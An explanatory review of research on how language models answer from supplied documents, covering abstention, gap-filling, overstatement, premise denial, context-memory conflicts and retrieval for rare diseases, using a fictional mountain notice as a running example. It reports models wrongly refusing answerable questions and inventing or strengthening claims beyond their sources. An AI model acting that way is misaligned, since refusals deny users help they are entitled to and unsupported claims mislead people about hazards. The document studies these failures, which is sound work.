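At first the models received the reference text with no instructions for using it. Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the question parts that the text did not cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Both also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts that the text did cover. They almost never withheld an answer that the text contained.

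Mohammadi then told the models to "Answer only from the reference material above" and to point out any part of the question that the material did not cover. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Both models could therefore keep to the source, but they often went beyond it without these instructions. Someone who pastes a notice into a chatbot and types a question is unlikely to add such instructions.

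### What the instruction did not stop

The errors that remained were mostly cases of strengthening:

| Reference text | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| "most programmes require 6.5" | "the score needed is 6.5" |
| "many job sites prohibit bots" | "No" |
| "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" | "you need explicit consent" |

An applicant with a score of 6.5 could take the first answer as good news and apply for a course that requires 7. The number really is in the source, which may be why the instruction didn't prevent the error. The instruction restricted where the model could get its information but not how firmly the model could state it. (Singha Roy and colleagues, who told models to match their claims to the evidence, did reduce overstatement.)

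With the instruction, Haiku added an unsupported claim to 2% of the parts that the source covered and Llama to 8%, although the rates were 17% and 19% under a stricter judge model.

This was a pilot by one author, who wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the human labels used to check the judge. The 30 cases were built from five questions, so they are not independent tests, and one of the two models also served as the main judge. The effect of the instruction is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the exact rates are unreliable. For example, Haiku's gap-filling rate without the instruction ranged from 40% on the question about family rights to 97% on one about automating job applications.

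Single answers are even less reliable. In earlier runs with the randomness setting at zero, one case received the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day, but all three runs six days later produced the opposite answer.

### When a text contains enough to answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The supported answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated notice can still be sufficient.

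The Skarn Fell notice is sufficient for a question about when to turn round but not for one about snow. If a walker asks both at once, the definition classes the notice as insufficient, even though it clearly answers the first. Mohammadi avoids this problem by scoring each part separately.

Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer when the text was insufficient, but were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance. In others, the text supplied a fact the model lacked, and the model filled in the rest from its training. A system that always declined to answer when the text was insufficient would lose these correct answers. That loss matters less when a wrong answer could injure someone, since a walker who asks about snow can't tell whether the answer is a lucky guess.

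### Nearly relevant pages

Models can make more errors when a page nearly answers the question than when it doesn't help at all. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied pages that name only a broad category when the answer is a specific member of it. One question was which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the page mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category.

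Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option for not having enough information. When the page mentioned neither the disease nor its family, Qwen2.5 7B chose the sixth option 84% of the time. When the page named only the family, the model chose that option just 55% of the time. Across three models of similar size, 45% to 59% of the answers given were correct when the page named only the family, compared with 84% to 95% when it named the disease.

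Rayeed and colleagues tested whether the family name itself caused the guessing by editing pages that named the right disease. One edit replaced the disease with its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models abstained 17 percentage points less often when given the family name than when those sentences were deleted. The pattern also appeared in questions about which species eat, hunt, infest or pollinate which others. In those questions, 22% to 28% of answers from category-level pages were correct, little better than choosing at random among the five species.

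An explicit instruction to decline when the page named only a category helped less than Mohammadi's did. It raised abstention by 15 points on those pages, but also by 9 points on pages that contained the answer.

Multiple choice probably exaggerates the danger, because a list of candidates encourages guessing. On 120 questions without a list, no model named the exact disease from a page that described only its family, and between 17.5% and 45% of the answers gave the family instead, which is as much as the page supports. The models were also small. Still, a page about a genus of mushrooms could plausibly lead a chatbot to make a confident statement about one species.

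### Why Minecraft is a useful test

To measure abstention properly, researchers need questions that a model cannot answer from its documents or its memory. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) took such questions from Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items and creatures. A wiki written by players records the date each page first appeared.

The researchers froze the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and let models search only that version. They wrote 700 questions that the frozen wiki could answer and 300 unanswerable ones about features whose pages were created later. A separate model checked the questions, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand.

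Mountain routes and advice on wild food also change faster than the documents about them, so a model has plenty of related text but lacks the new fact. But the wiki is a poor stand-in for a thinly documented subject in another respect. It is large and well maintained, so a search for a new item will usually find good pages on similar ones.

One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the item's page dates from July 2025. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour and that it would need information on whether a copper version existed. Qwen3 32B denied the premise, replying that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and so provided no points. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without a search, invented a value of eight.

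Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The averages were:

| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denial on unanswerable questions | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

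Some of the failures were lucky guesses. Without search, GPT-OSS 120B answered about 20% of the unanswerable questions correctly, although its training data ended before the new pages existed. New items often follow the rules for old ones, so the model could guess correctly. The benchmark still counts these answers as failures because the model had no evidence that the old rules applied.

### More searching, fewer admissions of ignorance

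Models correctly abstained more than three times as often after one search. A likely reason is that the retrieved list of armours shows that copper is missing. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents and on only 18.6% when it had them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the first result, because their figure includes questions that the documents did answer, where abstaining less is an improvement.

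Letting the model search again when it judged its passages inadequate lowered correct abstention by ten points and raised accuracy by less than one point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. After one search, it correctly declined to describe them. Further searches led it to the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, which it treated as the same creature and described instead. This is the same kind of error as confusing Skarn Fell with Scafell.

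Some of the harm from repeated searching may come from the extra text alone. In a comparison of 11 models, retrieving ten passages instead of five in a single search lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. If this carries over to other subjects, obscure ones are especially at risk, because a system that finds little the first time is the most likely to search again.

Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly but were no better at admitting ignorance. Neither size nor release date had a statistically significant link with correct abstention. With one search, the scores ran from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off. (Models differ as widely when they guess without documents: Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives a rate of 1% for one small model, and the firm's November 2026 test of GPT-6.2 Astra found 59%.)

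A sample of 27 models could miss a moderate link, and this one includes none of today's leading models. The finding on release dates also changed when Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials as abstentions. Several recent models, especially in the Qwen3.5 family, often deny that the new item exists, so whether they look cautious depends on how the scorer treats a denial.

### "There is no such thing"

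Thinking mode made premise denial more common. Without a search, it lowered correct abstention significantly in eight of the 13 models and raised it in none. Across all 13, it turned 372 abstentions into denials and 51 denials into abstentions. With one search, its average effect on correct abstention was close to zero, although correct abstention rose in some models and fell in others.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that recognised in their reasoning that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. On questions that lacked an essential detail, the models abstained between 18.6% and 41.4% of the time.

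A model with no information about bixonimania or copper horse armour can't tell that only the second exists. "I found nothing about this" is a defensible answer to both, but denying that they exist would be wrong for copper horse armour. The difference between denying something and reporting that nothing was found matters most when the question concerns a hazard, because "there is no rockfall on that route" and "I found no report of a rockfall" could lead a walker to different decisions.

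Thakur and colleagues did not tell the models that the game might contain items newer than their training data, so they don't know whether a reminder would reduce denials. This would be easy to test.

### A wrong page can look sufficient

Telling a model to abstain when information is missing does little to protect against a page that is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. The missing-evidence set excluded every passage that contained the answer. In the misleading set, one passage had its answer changed, for instance from the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and the other four contained no answer.

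The models were told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. When evidence was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the name planted in it.

Repeating the planted name is a failure by Setiawan's scoring, but it is also a faithful summary of a false page. The altered passage is sufficient in Joren and colleagues' terms, so checking only for sufficiency would not stop a model from answering. The models could not have relied on memory either, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages.

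Setiawan also tried a stricter check, in which the model answered once with the passages and once from memory, and abstained if two confident answers disagreed. This cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%. It also made them abstain on half of the questions they had answered correctly from good passages.

### The cost of declining too often

A model that declined every question would score perfectly on abstention but be useless, so *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often models decline questions that their documents answer. Its questions are about invented companies and products, so models cannot answer them from memory. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of 15 models at abstaining, scoring 95% in Japanese and 97% in English, but it wrongly declined 26% of the answerable questions. GPT-5 scored 90% and 93% on abstention and wrongly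 declined only 6.5%, so a high abstention score does not always come with so many wrong refusals. The test had only 54 answerable questions in each language, and both models are now old.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model that other researchers had trained to answer only from its documents. Its correct abstention rate was 89.3%, against 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted was about the same as before the training.

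Strict instructions can have a similar effect. When Thakur and colleagues gave models a single passage and told them to use nothing else, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Mohammadi's instruction did almost no harm by comparison, probably because his models always received the relevant text when it existed. In the Minecraft test, the single passage was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline many of them. The harm from a strict instruction therefore depends on how well the search works, and the search may work badly on obscure subjects.

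Some refusals occurred even when the source contained the answer. When asked which creature would make a cave spider run away, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that its text did not contain the answer, even though the top passage stated that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos".

### What to say about snow on Skarn Fell

Suppose the walker asks when to turn round and whether there will be snow, and a search finds only the club's notice. These answers would each go wrong in a different way:

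| Fault | Faulty answer |
|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Turn round by noon. Snow usually lies on the route until April, so take crampons. |
| Strengthening | Turn round by noon. The gully is safe whenever it is frozen, even after fresh snow. |
| Premise denial | Turn round by noon. There is no snow on the north route. |
| Excessive abstention | I have no information about conditions on Skarn Fell. |

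The last answer contains no false advice about snow, but it leaves out the noon rule, which the notice states clearly. A better answer would keep what the notice covers and mark where it stops:

> The walking club's notice tells walkers to turn round by noon and to cross the gully below the summit only when it is frozen. The notice doesn't mention snow, and I found no current report on conditions. I suggest checking with the club before you go.

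The word "frozen" could mislead a model in the same way as the traps in Mohammadi's cases. It suggests winter, so a model could easily infer, without support from the notice, that the club expects snow or would have mentioned snow if it mattered.

A chatbot could also add that walkers generally need an ice axe and crampons on steep, hard snow. This claim is unsupported under a strict rule that the chatbot may use only the notice. But it is worth including for a walker who might otherwise set out in trainers, as long as the chatbot puts it in its own sentence and labels it as general advice. If another search turns up a snow report for Scafell, the chatbot should name that mountain or leave the report out.

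## When the supplied text conflicts with what the model learned in training

The Skarn Fell notice does not mention snow, but its rule about ice contradicts much of what a model has probably learned. Ordinary advice for walkers treats ice as a hazard, whereas the notice allows people into the gully only when it is frozen. A model trained on thousands of ordinary pages could reverse the rule and tell the walker to cross only if there is no ice. To find out how often models follow their training instead of the supplied text, researchers alter a fact in the text, as Abbas and colleagues did, and check which version the model gives.

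### Who directed *Supercock*?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models who directed the obscure film *Supercock*, without giving them a document. The correct answer is Gus Trikonis. The next prompt put the sentence "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" before the same question. A model that answers "David Nutter" has followed the document, and one that answers "Gus Trikonis" has used its memory. The planted name has to be false because a correct name could have come from either the document or the model's memory.

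In another version, the model first answers from memory. The user then says that a new source disagrees, supplies the false sentence and asks again.

The experiment used 450 facts, mostly about films and books, divided into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | All facts, false sentence only | Obscure facts, after an answer from memory | Famous facts, after an answer from memory |
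|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% |

Models that had not yet answered nearly always followed the supplied text over their training, even when that text was a single sentence. Once they had answered, most models changed their answer much more often on obscure facts than on famous ones.

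The instructions mattered even more. When told to answer "Based ONLY on the following document", all five models gave the false answer practically every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models gave the false answer 6% to 12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

Without a document, the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of these "conflicts" the false sentence contradicted a wrong guess. The obscure facts are a fair substitute for a thinly documented subject, but testing with them can't show whether a model remembered a fact weakly or not at all.

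### How the wording changes the result

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, with statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". They paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals to make over 47,000 prompts, and added smaller sets of facts about books, companies, athletes and languages. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Seventeen of the models also relied more on memory when the question was about a frequently mentioned country, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

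Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the study's measure of frequency may not reflect how often facts appear in the training data. If the first explanation is right, rarity could matter less in newer models. But even the least-mentioned country has far more written about it than a little-visited mountain does.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Replacing the question about a capital with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points in one model, though the paper's abstract puts the largest change at 80. A fluent passage supporting the false capital was also more persuasive than the bare sentence in all 31 models. A figure for how often a model follows documents therefore depends heavily on how the researchers worded the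 test.

### Facts that keep changing

A model may have seen a fact often but in several versions, or rarely but always in the same form. Jeripity Venkata measured these two properties separately, using page views to estimate how often a model had probably seen a fact. To estimate how consistently sources stated the fact, Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. The two measures were unrelated (a correlation of −0.002), and only page views predicted whether a model would keep its own answer. Edit counts are a crude measure of consistency, because they cover the whole entry and not just the fact in question. A film's entry can be edited many times, for example, while the director it lists stays the same.

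Research on facts that do change gave a different result. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes DynamicQA, a test that compares fixed facts with facts that vary over time or with a person's point of view. Documents shifted the models' answers less for changeable facts than for fixed ones, even though a model that has seen several versions of a fact ought to be easier to correct. Changeability was also a better predictor of how much the answers shifted than popularity was. Jeripity Venkata gives the correlations as −0.27 for change over time and −0.10 for popularity, so change explains about 7% of the variation and popularity about 1%.

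The effect is modest, but it involves the kind of fact that ranger bulletins are meant to correct. If it also applies to mountain conditions, a model could still describe a route as open after reading that it has closed.

Augenstein also warns against using tests with planted contradictions to estimate how often models reject supplied text in real searches. Her group compared such tests with real web evidence about disputed claims. They found that direct conflicts were rare in the real evidence and that the artificial tests exaggerated the rate of rejection.

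### Why summaries of rare subjects still go wrong

Given these experiments, it is puzzling that models make more mistakes on rare subjects even when they can search. If models accept supplied text most readily on facts they barely know, a model with no memory of Skarn Fell should follow the club's notice closely. But in *Think Before You Link*, models matched 31.1% of rare names to the wrong thing, compared with 8.4% of common names.

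The puzzle comes partly from comparing different kinds of error. The planted-fact tests record which of two short answers a model gives. A summary can name the right mountain and gully and still omit the condition "only when frozen", and weak memory of the subject doesn't prevent that omission.

One proposed explanation for the rest is that when a model writes about a rare thing, it mixes in what it learned about similar, more common things. For Skarn Fell, that would be general advice about ice or facts about Scafell. The argument needs five premises, and some have better evidence than others.

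Models retain little about rare things, and Kandpal and colleagues' experiments support this well. *TailNLG* (2026) reports that the names of rare things are less predictable to models than those of common things.

**It remembers a lot about common things of the same kind.** The same experiments support this too.

**When the wording overlaps, the common pattern can displace the rare one.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested this by training models from scratch on artificial statements. Pairs of statements shared most of their words but had different endings, and one ending appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The error rate followed the formula

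$$R = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here *P* is how many times more common the frequent statement is, and α and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. *R* is the rate at which the model gives the common ending to the rare prompt, divided by the rate at which it gives that ending to the common prompt. Raising *P* from 10 to 100 therefore adds as much error as raising it from 1 to 10, if the formula holds for values that low. Errors also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the sentence. When asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning, Qwen, an existing model, answered with Yoshua Bengio, who fits only the second half of the description.

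Evidence from ordinary questions is weaker. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of the wrong names models gave were more popular than the right ones. But if the right name is obscure, most possible wrong names will be more popular anyway. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues found that models choosing between two similar scientists made *fewer* errors when the wrong one was more famous. The researchers suspect that a strong link between a person and a particular prize or institution misleads the model, rather than fame itself.

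**Models still follow common patterns from training when the correct information is in the supplied text, although findings on this conflict.** Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions in which the obvious choice was wrong for a reason stated in the prompt. Their introductory example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, the usual choice over short distances, although the car has to be there. Error rates across the questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave a cat in Schrödinger's box a 50% chance of being alive, even though the prompt described the cat as dead. In *Think Before You Link*, a search for "Islamic tradition" returned the correct page, *Islamic culture*, in second place, but the model chose *Islamic family law*.

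Supplying the facts nearly eliminated errors about scientists. When the prompt gave only two scientists' names and a description, eight model settings were wrong on 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions. Adding both scientists' profiles reduced the error rates to between 0% and 3.4%.

Hu and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model will produce the more frequent of two associations. The basic form of their argument assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. A good document should change it, so the theorem can't establish that intrusion continues once the right page is in the prompt.

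Material learned in training may intrude more often when the subject is rarer, but this is still conjecture. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) built the closest test, *MemoReason*, from the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They made ten versions of each text with invented names, dates and numbers, then asked nine models the same questions about the real and invented versions. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers depended on the altered details, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions.

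Unfamiliar names therefore make a text harder to use. But if the models were recalling facts about the original subject, their wrong answers should often have matched the real ones. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions did. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, but the models may still have drawn on other subjects or general patterns, which the figure would miss. Accuracy also fell as the share of altered details rose towards half, then partly recovered as more were changed. A text that mixes familiar and unfamiliar details may be harder to use than one in which everything is new, and a page on Skarn Fell that mentions Scafell would be such a mixture.

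Many errors on rare subjects have simpler explanations than a conflict with training. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) examined 1,200 failures on questions about images and found that 38% occurred because the collection lacked the subject or the search missed it. Only 8% were wrong answers written from the right document. Models may also reason slightly worse about unfamiliar subjects, although the effect can be tiny. In *CommonWhy* (2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 68.5% on common subjects and 67.9% on rare ones.

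A direct test would use two notices that differ only in the place they name, Scafell or Skarn Fell. Each would contain one instruction that fits ordinary advice about ice and one that contradicts it. If common patterns from training affect the summaries, there should be more errors on the contradictory instruction, and the difference should be larger for Skarn Fell. None of these studies made that comparison.

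### What happens inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which bring forward information from earlier words, and a *feed-forward* part, which is thought to store much of what the model learned in training. Both add to a running internal state that the model uses to predict the next word. Some attention heads mainly copy earlier text, so an answer can draw on the document through these heads and on what the model learned in training through the feed-forward parts.

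Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured how much Llama 2 7B drew on the document and how much on what it had learned in training, using answers that people had already checked against their documents. For each attention head, they compared the passages it attended to with the words the model wrote. For each feed-forward part, they measured how much it changed the prediction of the next word. Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 used the document more in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones. In unfaithful answers, the feed-forward parts of the later layers changed the prediction more.

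The researchers then altered the model's internal workings to test whether these differences caused unfaithful answers. Disrupting the copying heads or amplifying the later feed-forward parts made the model less likely to give answers known to be faithful, and had a far larger effect than the same changes elsewhere. The model had usually attended to the right passage but lost the information while writing.

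Newer work supports the account of stored knowledge. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that when three open models processed a subject's name, their feed-forward parts added facts associated with it. These facts were about the subject itself, though, not a more common related subject. Augenstein's group, however, could remove most of the feed-forward units they studied without significantly changing a model's predictions, so memory may not be mainly in the feed-forward parts.

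Sun and colleagues also found that the copying heads worked better, and the feed-forward parts added less, when the model had already learned the answer in training. This could help explain the puzzle, because a model that had learned nothing about a subject might also be worse at using a page about it. But they compared correct answers when the model had learned the answer with unfaithful answers when it hadn't, so the difference may come from whether the answers were faithful rather than from what the model had learned.

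### Detecting unfaithful answers from internal signals

Sun and colleagues used their two measurements to build a detector, and Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) built a more accurate one, RAGLens, in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. RAGLens uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise. One in Llama 3.1 8B became active on unsupported numbers and dates, such as "at the age of 34" in an answer whose source gave no age. RAGLens learns which features tend to accompany unfaithful answers.

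Researchers score such detectors by the chance that they rank a random unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On two test sets and two Llama 2 models, RAGLens scored 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for Sun and colleagues' detector. But RAGLens depends on suitable training examples. A version trained on a narrower set of summaries scored only 0.53 on one of the main tests.

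Xiong and colleagues also told the model which words looked suspicious and asked it to revise. Among 45 answers that people checked, the number with unsupported content fell from 32 to 25, still more than half.

These tools need access to the model's internal state, which a walker using a commercial chatbot doesn't have. The tests also used old, small models and did not separate rare subjects from common ones.

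### Making the model copy

Copying the source's wording is a more direct remedy. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared six models' answers to the same 839 questions and observed that the models that copied more from their documents made fewer unsupported statements. They then tried three ways of making models copy. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V3, with faithfulness averaged over two automatic scores and three test sets. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent prose.

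| Method | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Source sentences, selected and reordered | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Source sentences with short links between them | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| A draft revised until it copies enough | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Pure copying was the most faithful method and the least fluent. Adding a few linking words lowered faithfulness by ten points, perhaps because these words can add claims. "The gully is safe to cross only when frozen, so turn round by noon" copies almost everything from the Skarn Fell notice, but "so" adds a reason for the noon rule that the notice doesn't give. Repeated revision gave the best balance of faithfulness and fluency, but took several rounds of writing per answer.

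Long and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that copy from the supplied text, using only 365 examples. On a test whose passages contradict accepted facts, their version of Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The best rival method, trained on 18,000 examples, reached 80.2%. Their analysis suggests that the training made the model rely less on its memory but barely changed how it processed the passage.

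Such a model would also more reliably repeat the claims of a false page, like a bixonimania preprint. Long and colleagues acknowledge that copying can reproduce errors and bias in the source.

Copying sentences from the source can also leave out important information. A copied sentence keeps any condition it contains but loses one stated only in the heading above it, as with the charity's advice on high-fat food, which is for pancreatic cancer patients who have lost weight. Long and colleagues measured faithfulness, fluency and relevance to the question, none of which would detect a missing warning.

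A chatbot can paraphrase the parts of a source where a change of wording is less likely to hurt anyone. For Skarn Fell, it could quote the sentence about the gully in full and paraphrase the advice about water.

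## Retrieval for rare diseases

Copying a source faithfully helps only if the search has found the right source, and in medicine the search often misses it, even on common subjects. The most detailed evidence comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the search results, the passages the models cited and the final answers.

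The study used 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question twice, once alone and once with the top 16 passages from a collection of PubMed articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Each question came with a list of statements that a correct answer must contain. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported any of them.

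### What the search missed and what the models ignored

Only 22% of the passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16. No passages were relevant for 31% of the questions. Together, the passages supported a third of the essential statements.

The models then chose badly among the passages they had. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant ones and Llama 28%, and more than half of the passages that each model cited were irrelevant. Adding the passages made the answers slightly worse:

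| Change after adding passages, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every essential statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o's six-point fall is 12 answers out of 200, so some of it could be chance. Answers averaged about 20 statements, and one mistake was enough to fail an answer, so the first row can move much more than the second. The retrieval figures are more reliable than these small declines.

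The experts judged each statement's accuracy against a reference answer and their own medical knowledge, so a statement could be faithful to its source and still be marked inaccurate. Without retrieval, for example, GPT-4o classified a prolactin level of 28 as normal, but when given a passage that put the upper limit at 25, it classified the level as abnormal. That limit did not fit the question. Asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies had used that dose. A search about whether poison ivy is contagious returned pages on the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

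The omissions matter more for obscure subjects. When none of the retrieved passages supported an essential statement, Llama included it 44.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% when it was given no passages. So an incomplete set of documents can lead a model to leave out a warning it would otherwise have given from memory.

Kim and colleagues improved the results by filtering out irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over its score without retrieval, and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6 points, though GPT-4o gained only on the two hardest of five tests. I expect searching with the first answer to help less with a rare disease, because the model would know little about the disease when it wrote that answer.

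### Diagnosis gets harder as diseases get rarer

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models know about rare diseases when given no documents. They gave each model a list of a real patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for a ranked list of five possible diseases. The table shows how often the first disease was correct. "Less rare" diseases affect at least one person in 100,000, and "ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer.

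| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the best of eight small open models on ultra-rare diseases | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| A plain retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Most of the small models scored about 40% on the less rare diseases, and all eight scored under 5% on the rarest. Accuracy also fell with rarity within the ultra-rare group. One Qwen model was right for 18.2% of patients whose disease affects one to nine people in a million, and for 0.4% of those with a rarer disease.

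The retriever in the last row compares the patient's findings with curated profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings. It does not search for documents or write text. Its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was too small to be statistically reliable, and its true accuracy is uncertain because curators built many of the profiles from the same papers as the patient records. It scored 49.4% on ultra-rare diseases before Jiang and colleagues corrected for this overlap, and 5.2% under their strictest correction. It scored 23.0% on 243 patients from three independent collections, which supports the higher end of the range, although its scores on the individual collections ranged from 0% to 53.8%.

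The models' scores also fall less steeply with rarity than they appear to, because neurofibromatosis type 1, a fairly well-known disease, accounts for more than a third of the less rare cases. The small models do roughly nine to 25 times worse on the rarest diseases when every patient counts equally, but two to six times worse when every disease counts equally.

A rare disease can still be well documented. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that on another benchmark, RareArena, accuracy did not decline with prevalence but was linked to how often PubMed mentions the disease. They tried to separate the effects of rarity and documentation by matching diseases with similar numbers of recorded cases. The gap in accuracy remained, but they had only 13 matched pairs.

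The diseases in such tests may also be unusually well documented. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026), which used the same collection of patient records, reports a median of 34 recorded findings for the diseases tested, against 12 across the whole catalogue. A profile-matching system would have much less information about a typical rare disease.

These scores show that models have little reliable memory of very rare diseases, so anything a model adds from memory to fill a gap in its documents is more likely to be wrong than it would be for a common disease. Readers may get no warning, because the small models' stated confidence stayed far too high on the rarest cases. The scores don't measure the faithfulness of summaries, because the models were given no sources.

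### When the answer is in the collection

Retrieval looks much better when the search can reach a document containing the answer. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published case reports about patients whom standard guidelines did not cover. Each question described a patient and asked for the next step, such as an unusual test or treatment. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and 82% with retrieved reports.

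That gain of 26 points is the strongest evidence that documents help where medical knowledge is sparse. It agrees with Cho and Lee's finding that search helped most on subjects where the model's own knowledge was weakest. Kim and colleagues asked mostly about subjects where GPT-4o's knowledge was already strong, so their passages had less to add and were more likely to worsen its answers.

The 82% is close to a best case because the search collection contained the report behind every question, although the researchers had changed details such as the patient's age to prevent exact matches. GPT-5.2 also extracted the questions and answers from the reports and graded the results. This is a modest concern, since eight physicians reviewed the questions and physicians agreed with 93% of the grades they checked. Even when Lee and colleagues gave the models the right report directly, the models made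 a significant number of errors, so better search alone would not eliminate them.

Zhong and colleagues also report that retrieval significantly improved the accuracy of open models in diagnosing rare diseases, though they advise caution with small ones. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist judged the retrieved material fully relevant for 48 of 104 questions. Across 25 models, retrieval raised average accuracy from 67% to 75% on all 104 questions and from 68% to 81% on those 48, which implies a gain of only about four points on the other 56.

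Whether a search finds the correct disease depends partly on the search method. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system in which a language model re-orders the diseases that a first search proposes. For 340 patients, 30% of the total, the correct disease was not among the first 30 proposals, so the language model could not choose it. But LIRICAL, an older diagnostic tool, placed the correct disease in its top 30 for 183 of those patients.

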